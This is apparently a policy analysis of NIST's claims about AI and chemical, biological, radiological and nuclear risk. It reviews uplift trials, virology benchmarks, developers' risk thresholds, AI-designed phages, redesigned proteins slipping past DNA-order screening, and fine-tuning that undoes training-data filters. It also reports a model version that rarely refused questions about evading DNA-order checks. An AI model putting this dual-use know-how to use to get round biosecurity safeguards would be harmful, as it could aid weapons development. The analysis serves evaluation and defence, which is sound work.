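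Because the tasks were harmless, the results are hard to apply to an attack, and they could overstate or understate what an attacker could do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and never asked anyone to join the stages into one project. A real attacker would have none of these advantages and would probably have to work with a more difficult organism. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask another person for help. Some made little use of the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. A determined group with more time might do considerably better, with or without AI.

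### How far the trials support NIST's claim

The trials support NIST's claim about expertise, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. About 94% of the participants in the larger trial failed to complete the core tasks even though they had a working laboratory and all the materials. But nine people with almost no experience completed them, five without AI, so some beginners can gain the expertise this kind of work requires in two months.

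NIST's claim about materials and infrastructure remains untested, because the researchers provided both. It is still plausible, since a chatbot's advice can't replace a laboratory, but an attacker might gain access to one through a job, a university or a paid service. Both groups in the trial could use such a service, sending DNA to an outside company and getting its sequence back within a day. Neither trial provides evidence about chemical agents, which NIST's sentence also covers.

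The trials give the least support to the words "will continue". The larger trial tested only one generation of models, and according to the reanalysis, the novices failed partly because of errors that newer models no longer make.

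## Tests of models and the risk levels set by developers

Because trials with human participants are slow, developers rely heavily on tests of the model alone, which they can easily repeat on each new version. They combine the results with expert opinion and occasional trials to set a risk level, which determines the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic now assign their strongest models to levels meant for models that could give significant help to people with little training. At first they did so because they could not rule out such help, although they had not shown that the models could provide it.

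### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many of these tests are benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published one of the most widely used, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model. Of the 279 questions in the full set, 172 require an image. The images make the test more realistic because laboratory workers often have to diagnose problems by eye.

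To measure how hard the questions were, the test's creators gave virologists questions from their own specialities. The virologists could search the internet but not use language models, and they averaged 22.1%. The strict marking helps explain this low score. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Someone who was right about each statement 90% of the time would score about 59%. All-or-nothing marking can therefore turn a 15-point difference in accuracy on single statements into a 35-point difference in the final score.

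In the original study, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. SecureBio (2026) reported a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Differences of a few points between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% under Anthropic's old method of running the test, but Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55% after Anthropic updated the method.

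A model can also score well because its training data included the questions, or because the wording gives the answer away. SecureBio wrote a second version of the VCT with fewer such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. OpenAI has tried another remedy, a new test in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have run but not yet published (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

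### Why a high score is not uplift

The VCT compares a model with an expert, so it does not measure how much the model would help a person. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models scored 27.7% on the VCT, while o3, one of the models available to them, had scored 43.8% by itself in a separate study. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but the novices seem to have left much of the model's ability unused.

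According to Anthropic's testers, one likely reason is that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

SecureBio also excluded refused questions from its scores, and it cautions that the results do not describe the help available to ordinary users. The scores therefore do not show how refusals differ between versions of a model. For example, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

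A very low score can be enough to rule out serious risk without harder tests, because a model that knows almost nothing about virology is unlikely to help anyone much. A high score removes that reassurance without showing that the model is dangerous. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, and o3 had already scored nearly twice that in 2025. Once every leading model passes such a test, it can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, and developers have to rely on harder tests or on judgement.

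### RAND's automated grader

Multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model can write usable instructions. Having experts mark written instructions takes time and money, so RAND researchers tried to automate the marking. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, June 2025), they asked 11 language models to answer knowledge questions and to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats. An automated grader then marked the protocols against the researchers' rubrics.

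GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, but both were old by the time the report appeared, so the ranking is of little use for judging the models then in use. Scores also rose with general reasoning ability across the 11 models, a finding less likely to become outdated. If that pattern holds, a company that improves its model's reasoning will probably also make it better at laboratory protocols, even without intending to.

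In preliminary checks, the grader matched human experts at applying the rubrics. Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions, and they listed the order of steps and the clarity of the writing as unsolved problems in the rubrics. These gaps are serious because a protocol with the right steps in the wrong order may be useless. Even a perfect grader would show only that a protocol meets the rubric. Beginners would have to try the protocol in a laboratory to show whether they could follow it.

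### How test results become a risk level

Under both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. In June 2025, the technology news site BGR quoted OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. A model reaches Anthropic's equivalent, now called CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and then use it.

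Both thresholds describe uplift in the real world rather than a numerical score. No company can test that uplift directly, so someone has to decide what a set of test scores implies about it. The table shows how the two companies have decided.

| Date | Model | Level | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Medium | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
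| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out the help described by the threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, thinking version | High | Same approach as for ChatGPT agent |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Treated "conservatively" as CB-1; too weak in judgement and new ideas for CB-2 |
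| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | Strong at literature review and computation, poor at judging novelty |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | OpenAI "determined" that they meet the threshold |

OpenAI considered the risk from o1-preview limited because the experts the model could help already knew a great deal, and because OpenAI assumed, without testing this, that novices would still lack laboratory skills.

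### Acting without proof

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes ten kinds of evaluation of Claude Opus 4, including trials with participants, virology questions and expert red-teaming. After these tests, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of security measures and limits on use. It therefore released the model under those measures, without claiming to have shown that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

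OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. In June 2025, OpenAI had still rated o3 below High. In July, it treated the agent as High and switched on the associated safeguards, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. It then treated the thinking version of GPT-5 similarly.

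Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The High threshold does describe that ability, but OpenAI had decided only to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

Acting early is sensible when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. In an invented example, restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions does 50. Restriction then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A company that put the probability at 3% would choose the same risk level as one that put it at 90%, so outsiders can't infer from the level alone how likely the developer thinks the danger is.

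False alarms do cause problems, mostly for legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company wanted to stop blocking harmless work, but it kept its restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology.

A risk level also protects nobody unless the company applies the safeguards that go with it. A week after that change, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors were presumably a less worrying group than the general public, but Anthropic still downgraded its own February assessment of the risk as a result of the lapse.

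### The system cards of late 2026

Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 more firmly in the summary of the system card than in the detailed section, which is the better guide to the evidence. In the summary, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has treated earlier models as CB-1 as a precaution. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model "may" cross the threshold.

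Anthropic is also unlikely to settle the question soon. It says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is a reasonable use of staff, but it means that the best-equipped testers have little reason to find out how much a novice could really do with their model, which is what NIST would most need to know.

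Anthropic now concentrates on a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Experts tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements of uplift, because nobody attempted the same work without the model.

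Anthropic also ran an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Biologists worked in teams with experts in language models. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests a model can make up for much of a trained biologist's unfamiliarity with a neighbouring field. But there were only five teams, and all of them had the model.

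Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card, quotes the results of a similar team exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed their task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Taken at face value, the graders' estimate means the new model made the teams more than seven times as fast. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may mostly have helped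 them produce unworkable plans quickly.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complained, fairly, that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have reached that threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes, so anyone comparing a rating from early 2026 with a later one should check that both refer to the same threshold.

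OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company "determined" that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. This wording is firmer than in 2025, when OpenAI decided to "treat" a model as High. The new models' scores do not explain the change, since results on the tests for the High level had fallen slightly and SecureBio found no distinct increase in biological ability. OpenAI may have grown more confident as evidence accumulated over several models, or it may have stopped distinguishing between the two terms.

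The same uncertainty about thresholds affects OpenAI's newer tests. In one, an outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, equivalent to several weeks of real work, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. According to the account quoted by Turner, there is not yet even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift. In another test, two experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. Anthropic's testers reported a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring about new weapons but much less so about known ones, because an attacker needs no original ideas to use them.

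### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic both name chemical weapons in their thresholds, but most of their published tests concern biology. In the GPT-6.2 system card, the headings for the evaluations behind the High and Critical levels mention only biological capabilities. All three of Anthropic's automated tests for known weapons are about viruses. Anthropic's evidence on chemical weapons comes from red-teaming, in which two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it a score of 0. This disagreement makes the rating much less certain for chemical weapons than for biological weapons, even though the companies issue a single rating for both.

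The Department of Homeland Security's report, published in full in June 2024, is wider in scope but does not fill the gap. Executive Order 14110 had told the department to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce all four kinds of weapon, and to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators. The report's warning about such attacks is therefore an informed judgement rather than an experimental result. Its point about gaps in regulation concerned only biology and chemistry.

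Models are tested for nuclear risk, but mostly out of public view. Anthropic has left the assessment of nuclear and radiological risk to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and does not publish the results. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in biology, because a list of the answers a model got right could reveal classified information. In August 2025 the company described a filter, developed with the agency, that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the filter classifies conversations and does not show how much the model could contribute to a weapon.

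For radiological weapons, there is hardly any public evidence. The difficulty of obtaining radioactive material is still somewhat reassuring, but no published test of a current model provides evidence of how much an AI adviser could help.

### NIST's finding and the models that followed

NIST limited its finding of minimal assistance to models available "at the time these studies were conducted". SecureBio's chart shows VCT scores rising from late 2023 to late 2026, with the newest models far above the expert average. NIST's qualification was therefore necessary, and its finding now applies only to older models.

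NIST was writing about the likelihood of an attack, whereas benchmarks measure only knowledge, so the newer results do not prove the opposite of what NIST inferred. The developers' ratings add their judgement of how much that knowledge could help a person, but much of that judgement is precautionary. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was one of the two studies behind NIST's inference. In November 2026, however, OpenAI determined that its newest models had reached the level it had defined as meaningful help to novices.

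## AI tools that design molecules and organisms

A design tool can propose a molecule, protein or genome that nobody has seen before, whereas a language model mostly provides existing knowledge. The Profile covers design tools in two sentences and links to one paper in support, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Since NIST wrote the Profile, researchers have used AI to design working viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Others have found a gap in the checks on DNA orders and closed most of it.

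### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argued that language models make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools increase the maximum harm that the most capable actors could do.

He compared a world without language models or design tools to worlds with one or both. With neither, most people cannot get hold of a biological agent, and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would let more people cause the harm those few already can. Design tools alone would let about the same few actors cause greater harm. With both, more people could cause this greater harm.

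The two effects multiply if the new attackers can also use the design tools. If language models raised the number of capable attackers tenfold and design tools raised the deaths from each attack tenfold, expected deaths would rise by a factor of 100. If only the original attackers could use the design tools, the factor would be 19. The combined risk therefore depends heavily on whether language models make design tools usable by people who could not otherwise operate them. Sandbrink thought a language model might let people run a design tool with plain instructions, help them turn a design into something physical, or eventually become a better designer than the specialised tools.

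He gave three reasons to worry about design tools in particular. Some biologists think evolution limits natural pathogens by forcing a trade-off between deadliness and the ability to spread, and a human designer might escape that limit. States might also find biological weapons more attractive if design made them more predictable. The United States left the ones it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Researchers have since properly tested his third concern, about DNA orders.

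Sandbrink called the risks from design tools "largely speculative" and wrote that the tools of 2023 could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. He considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, because few people would want to attempt it and the design work would take considerable skill even with AI. NIST was also cautious, writing that design tools "may augment" what language models provide. But NIST had said that the Profile would leave out speculative risks, and the only source it links on design tools describes their risks as mostly speculative.

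The division between access and ceiling is also less clear than the scheme suggests. Sandbrink noted that design tools could lower barriers as well, if their designs worked the first time and needed no laboratory testing. That condition matters a great deal because most of the difficulty seems to lie in testing.

### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

Unlike chatbots, which learn from text, design tools learn from scientific data, such as the structures of molecules and their measured effects. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sorts large biological models by whether they were trained on genomes, gene activity or proteins.

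A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. To train a protein model, software hides some of the letters and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. The model learns which sequences evolution tends to allow, much as a language model learns which words tend to go together. Scientists can then use it to estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein, and they use related models to write new sequences.

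A design tool outputs a scored sequence or chemical structure, usually as one of many candidates. The output doesn't include advice on which candidate to choose, how to make it or what to do when the experiment fails. The user has to decide what to ask for, run the software, recognise a bad answer and work in a laboratory. A beginner would get very little from such a tool alone, which is why Sandbrink associated design tools with sophisticated actors.

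Design tools are also small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of a widely used protein model with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The executive order behind the Profile reserved the term "dual-use foundation model" for systems with at least tens of billions. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. For the largest of these models, that gives

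6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 6% of the order's special reporting threshold for biological models.

Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so no company can refuse a user's request or watch for suspicious use. Any safeguard has to be built into the model or applied between the design and the finished substance.

### A drug-design model run in reverse

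The best-known demonstration with a design tool is from chemistry. In 2021, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small American drug-discovery company to a conference on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, Urbina and colleagues, a team of four that included two people from the company, examined how someone could misuse the company's software, and they published the result in 2022.

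The software proposes molecules, predicts their properties, and uses the predictions to steer its next proposals. It normally rewards a predicted medical effect and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers changed it to reward both. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their chosen score. These included known chemical weapons absent from its training data, as well as new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons.

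The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether a chemist could make them, and they withheld details of the method. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a tool built for medicine and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular new molecule is toxic.

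There are good reasons to doubt many of the toxicity predictions. Urbina and colleagues reported that the new molecules lay in a region entirely separate from the thousands of pesticides, pollutants and drugs used to train the main toxicity model. They seem to have found this alarming, and in one way it is, but a model is usually least reliable about things unlike its training data. Still, the search rediscovered known weapons, which suggests that it was moving toward toxic molecules.

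The highest scores among a very large number of candidates are also likely to be the most inflated by prediction error. In an invented example where true toxicity and the error in predicting it each have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, a molecule predicted to be 1,000 times as toxic as the average candidate would typically be only about 30 times as toxic, because half of its apparent lead (on a logarithmic scale) would be prediction error.

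Even with a correct toxicity score, an attacker would still have most of the work to do, and the score is not evidence about whether they could do it. They would first have to work out how to make a molecule nobody has made before and keep it from breaking down. They would then face the same problems of quantity, safety and delivery as with any chemical weapon.

In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues at Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich agreed that the experiment was a wake-up call but wanted people to see it in context. One of them had also co-written the original paper. They mainly argued that chemists already know how to make the traditional chemical weapons, so an attacker would find it easier to use one of those than to develop something new. Using a new substance as a weapon would also still be illegal, since the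 Chemical Weapons Convention bans such use of any toxic chemical. They noted that people had similarly feared 3D printing would help buyers get around export controls on equipment, which had not happened in the way people first expected.

This reply is strong for small groups, because they mostly lack the means to make even the known weapons. It is weaker for a state with its own chemists, which could spend years on development and might value a substance that other countries are not looking for.

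### The first AI-designed viruses

Urbina and colleagues did not test their designs in a laboratory, but researchers have now done so with AI designs in biology. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the first complete genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) designed with generative AI. They released the work as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

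Scientists had been making viruses from their genetic sequences for years, as The New York Times (2026) noted in its report on the study, but they had copied sequences found in nature. AI had also already designed single proteins. A whole genome is much harder to design because its genes and control elements have to work together, according to *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes*, an account by Arc Institute, the nonprofit laboratory where the team worked. When the institute introduced its genome model Evo 2 earlier in 2025, the model's designs for a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes existed only on a computer.

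The researchers in the new study used a small, well-studied phage as a template. McCarty reports in *AI-Designed Phages* that they chose 302 candidate genomes, built 285 of them and found that 16 of those worked, a success rate of 5.6%. One design that failed was almost a copy of the natural phage, so close resemblance to a working virus did not guarantee that a design would work.

The evidence on how original the designs were is mixed. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, for Scientific American, that all of the working phages are more than 90% similar to existing ones. But electron microscopy confirmed that one of them used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of evolution, so the models had done more than make small changes to the template.

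A success rate of 5.6% is excellent for harmless phages that infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, because a laboratory can test hundreds of them. At that rate, a team that built 50 designs would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one that works. The same rate would be a serious obstacle for a virus that infects people, because each test would be slow and dangerous, and growth in a dish would reveal little about how the virus spreads between people. Such a virus would probably also be harder to design, and the phage study provides no basis for estimating its success rate.

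So the study is good evidence that AI can design a working virus, but very limited evidence that AI increases the maximum harm someone could cause. King and colleagues also had no comparison group of virologists designing phages by older methods, just as Urbina and colleagues had no comparison group of chemists looking for toxic molecules with a textbook. Both studies show what a tool can produce but don't measure uplift, which the language-model trials at least tried to do.

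### What biological models have not learned

Sceptics of design tools can point to weaknesses in the models as well as to the laboratory work that remains. *ViroBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models trained on DNA and RNA on viruses in 18 scenarios. The models did worse on viruses distantly related to those in their training data, and worse again when the test data came from a later period than the training data. This is a problem for anyone hoping to design something that evolution has not produced, since such a design is by definition outside the training data.

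The same benchmark, *ViroBench*, found that the sequences a model rates as most likely are not reliably the ones that would function. A generative model learns to imitate the statistics of real genomes, and a sequence can match those statistics but still contain a fatal fault. *ViroBench* describes this mismatch as a hidden security risk. It is presumably also reassuring, because a user who can't trust the model's score has to build and test the candidates. The mismatch also means that a low likelihood does not show that a sequence would be harmless.

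*ViroBench* found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. A small model improved by 67.5% when its developers retrained it on more diverse data. This partly weakens the sceptics' argument, because diverse data may be easier to obtain than much more computing power. It also suggests that controlling data could be an effective safeguard.

The sceptical case is strongest when applied to today's tools. Their weaknesses explain why a skilled team with a good laboratory is still needed, but the phage study shows that such a team can succeed despite them. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers do not have a good sense of how quickly early signs of design ability might turn into full ability.

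### Redesigned proteins and the checks on DNA orders

Most designs have to pass through a company that makes DNA to order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this stage a "key choke point", because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Many of these companies compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous, though mostly voluntarily.

In 2023, Sandbrink warned that AI would make this screening method less reliable, because a design tool might produce a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a quite different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on existing screening systems in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. In their tests, which were done entirely on computers, thousands of redesigned sequences got through.

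The team developed patches for the flaw with four DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, an overview of the work. The patches updated the threat databases and adjusted the screening software. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reported that in a second trial the patched systems caught 97% of the sequences considered most dangerous.

The remaining 3% is hard to interpret because it is a share of computer predictions, and the researchers said they did not know how the proteins would behave in reality. Sandbrink had already written that it was unclear how often a redesigned protein would keep its function. If most do not, the original gap was smaller than it looked, and so was the benefit of closing it. The study settled only the part of his warning about detection.

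The team also tested only single proteins, which are much simpler than viral genomes and cannot spread from person to person. A patch protects only the companies that install it, which is one reason Sandbrink wanted screening to be compulsory. Software can compare a redesigned toxin with the known original, but it would have no such reference for a harmful protein with no known relative. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant challenge for the future. The patches therefore deal better with new versions of known threats than with the higher ceiling of harm that Sandbrink feared most.

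Even so, this is the most encouraging episode in the evidence on design tools, because researchers measured a speculative risk and reduced it before anyone was known to have exploited it. The safeguard also works regardless of which AI tool, if any, produced the design.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

The other main safeguard is to train the model without dangerous data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, and no law required either group to exclude the data.

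Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, tested how well this works. They trained otherwise identical protein models with and without viral proteins, then compared them on several tasks. In one task, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each ranking and laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

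Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation on 31 viral datasets by 0.124 but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. The filter also blocked most of the benefit of model size on viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and only 0.071 with it, while on non-viral proteins it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. This is close to ideal for a developer, because most users want the model for something other than viruses.

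The effect varied considerably around the average. On this task, the researchers could be confident of an effect in only one family of viruses, and two other families showed almost none. The filter may therefore do little where the unfiltered model already performed poorly.

The protection also didn't last, because training the filtered models further on the missing data restored almost all of their lost performance. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing, or about 0.4% of the computing used for its original training. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. But much of the relevant data is public, and Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself.

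Limits on chemical data have a similar problem. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, published in July 2026, distinguishes between ordinary people, small committed groups and states, and concedes that a state could rebuild the missing data and models. The limits are therefore least effective against sophisticated actors, whom design tools are expected to make capable of greater harm. They are more useful against less skilled people, whom a language model might one day help to use those tools.

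Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious approach, which is to control access to data rather than to each model. Access would be tiered, as with laboratory safety levels, and the strictest controls would apply to data from which a model could learn how to make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Data that is already public can't be recalled, so the controls would be most useful for unpublished experimental results.

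Whether it would work depends on whether a model needs data on a particular virus to help design that virus, or can work from data on viruses in general, which would be much harder to restrict. Berke raised this question with Pappas in August 2026. Maiwald and colleagues' results, published two months later, favour the first possibility. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models did not readily make up the loss using data from the others. *ViroBench* also found weak extrapolation, which is consistent with this result. However, neither study tested the design of a whole virus, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, from a model family that performs relatively poorly on viral proteins.

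### How much lay beyond the reach of existing tools

NIST wrote in July 2024 that some of the capabilities it had described "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI [generative AI] tools". For design tools, that meant the "ideation and design" of new harmful agents. NIST should have treated ideation and design separately. Ideation was already possible in chemistry, since Urbina and colleagues had generated their 40,000 candidates for the conference in 2021, and NIST included their paper in its reference list. But existing tools could not yet design, in the fuller sense, an agent that would work when someone made it.

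AI can now design a complete working virus, but only a small phage with a natural template, and experts must build and test a few hundred candidates. None of these studies shows a design tool producing anything more dangerous to people than what already exists in nature, and none of the researchers tried to do this. NIST's sentence is still true, mostly because of the word "some", but it covers less than it did in 2024.

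The sentence is also easier to defend than it should be, because by "GAI tool" NIST mostly means a foundation model. Urbina and colleagues' software was a specialised molecule generator, so on that reading the sentence does not cover its abilities. Evo 2 fits the definition better, since its developers trained it on DNA from all domains of life and people can adapt it to many tasks. A protein model with a few hundred million parameters falls somewhere in between. SecureBio had urged NIST to discuss the biosecurity risks of both foundation models and biological design tools in its risk framework. NIST mentioned the tools in the Profile, but small ones are borderline cases under its definition.

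NIST also advised assessing whether design tools could do harm as they improve, but didn't say how to assess this. When its AI Safety Institute asked for information on chemical and biological models later in 2024, EBRC (2024), a research consortium in engineering biology, replied that methods for assessing their dual-use risks were "not yet well-established". Nearly two years later, Maiwald and colleagues could measure precisely how much worse a filtered model had become at predicting viral proteins, but they had no benchmark for estimating how much that loss reduced risk.

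## The suggested actions for CBRN risk

NIST's practical advice on CBRN risk is in the tables that fill most of the Profile. Of the 212 suggested actions, 31 carry the CBRN tag: 13 of the 58 under Govern, 4 of the 39 under Map, 9 of the 72 under Measure and 5 of the 43 under Manage. Most of them call for a policy, a plan or a test without specifying what it should contain.

Each action has a code. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, a subcategory of the AI RMF. The table groups the 31 actions by what they do.

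| Purpose | Suggested actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits, and stopping when a system exceeds them | GV-1.3-001, 002, 004, 006 and 007; GV-1.4-002; MP-1.1-004; MG-3.2-009 | 8 |
| Involving security experts and protecting whistleblowers | GV-2.1-004 and 005 | 2 |
| Anticipating misuse and testing for it | GV-1.2-002; GV-1.3-003; GV-3.2-001 and 005; GV-4.1-002; MP-4.1-008; MP-5.1-004; MS-1.1-004, 005 and 008; MS-1.3-001 and 002; MS-2.3-004; MS-2.6-006 and 007 | 15 |
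| Controlling training data | MP-4.1-005; MS-2.6-002; MG-3.1-004 | 3 |
| Checking outputs and monitoring use | MG-2.2-001 and 005; MG-4.1-002 | 3 |

A search of the tables for the category's exact name returns only 29 of these, because GV-1.3-007 and GV-4.1-002 are tagged slightly differently, as "CBRN Information and Capability". GV-1.3-007 is the plan to halt a dangerous system.

### Limits and the plan to halt

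Several actions help an organisation decide what it will not accept. GV-1.3-001 lists factors, including possible malicious use, for sorting systems into risk tiers. The organisation identifies unacceptable and illegal uses under GV-1.3-004 and MP-1.1-004, and publishes an acceptable use policy under GV-1.4-002.

GV-1.3-002 is the most important of the group because it connects testing to the decision to release. NIST suggests setting "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and reviewing them as part of the "go" or "no-go" decision. A minimum makes sense for confabulation, which the action also covers, because a company wants accuracy above some level. A company could also set a minimum for its weapons safeguards, for example that the model must refuse 99% of a set of weapons requests. But a higher score on a test of weapons abilities is worse, so a limit on those abilities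 would have to be a maximum, which the action does not mention.

None of the 31 actions contains a numerical threshold. This is reasonable because the Profile is voluntary and meant for every sector. NIST says a profile reflects the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources, and a hospital and a leading AI developer could not sensibly share one limit. A number would also soon have become outdated, given how quickly scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen. The developers with the most capable models have since written their own thresholds.

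The case for NIST not setting a numerical threshold is stronger than the case for not saying what form a threshold should take. NIST could have asked developers to write down, before testing, which result would stop a release, and to state it as how much more the model helps a user than the internet alone does. Without a limit set in advance, a company can always pass by choosing one after it sees the results.

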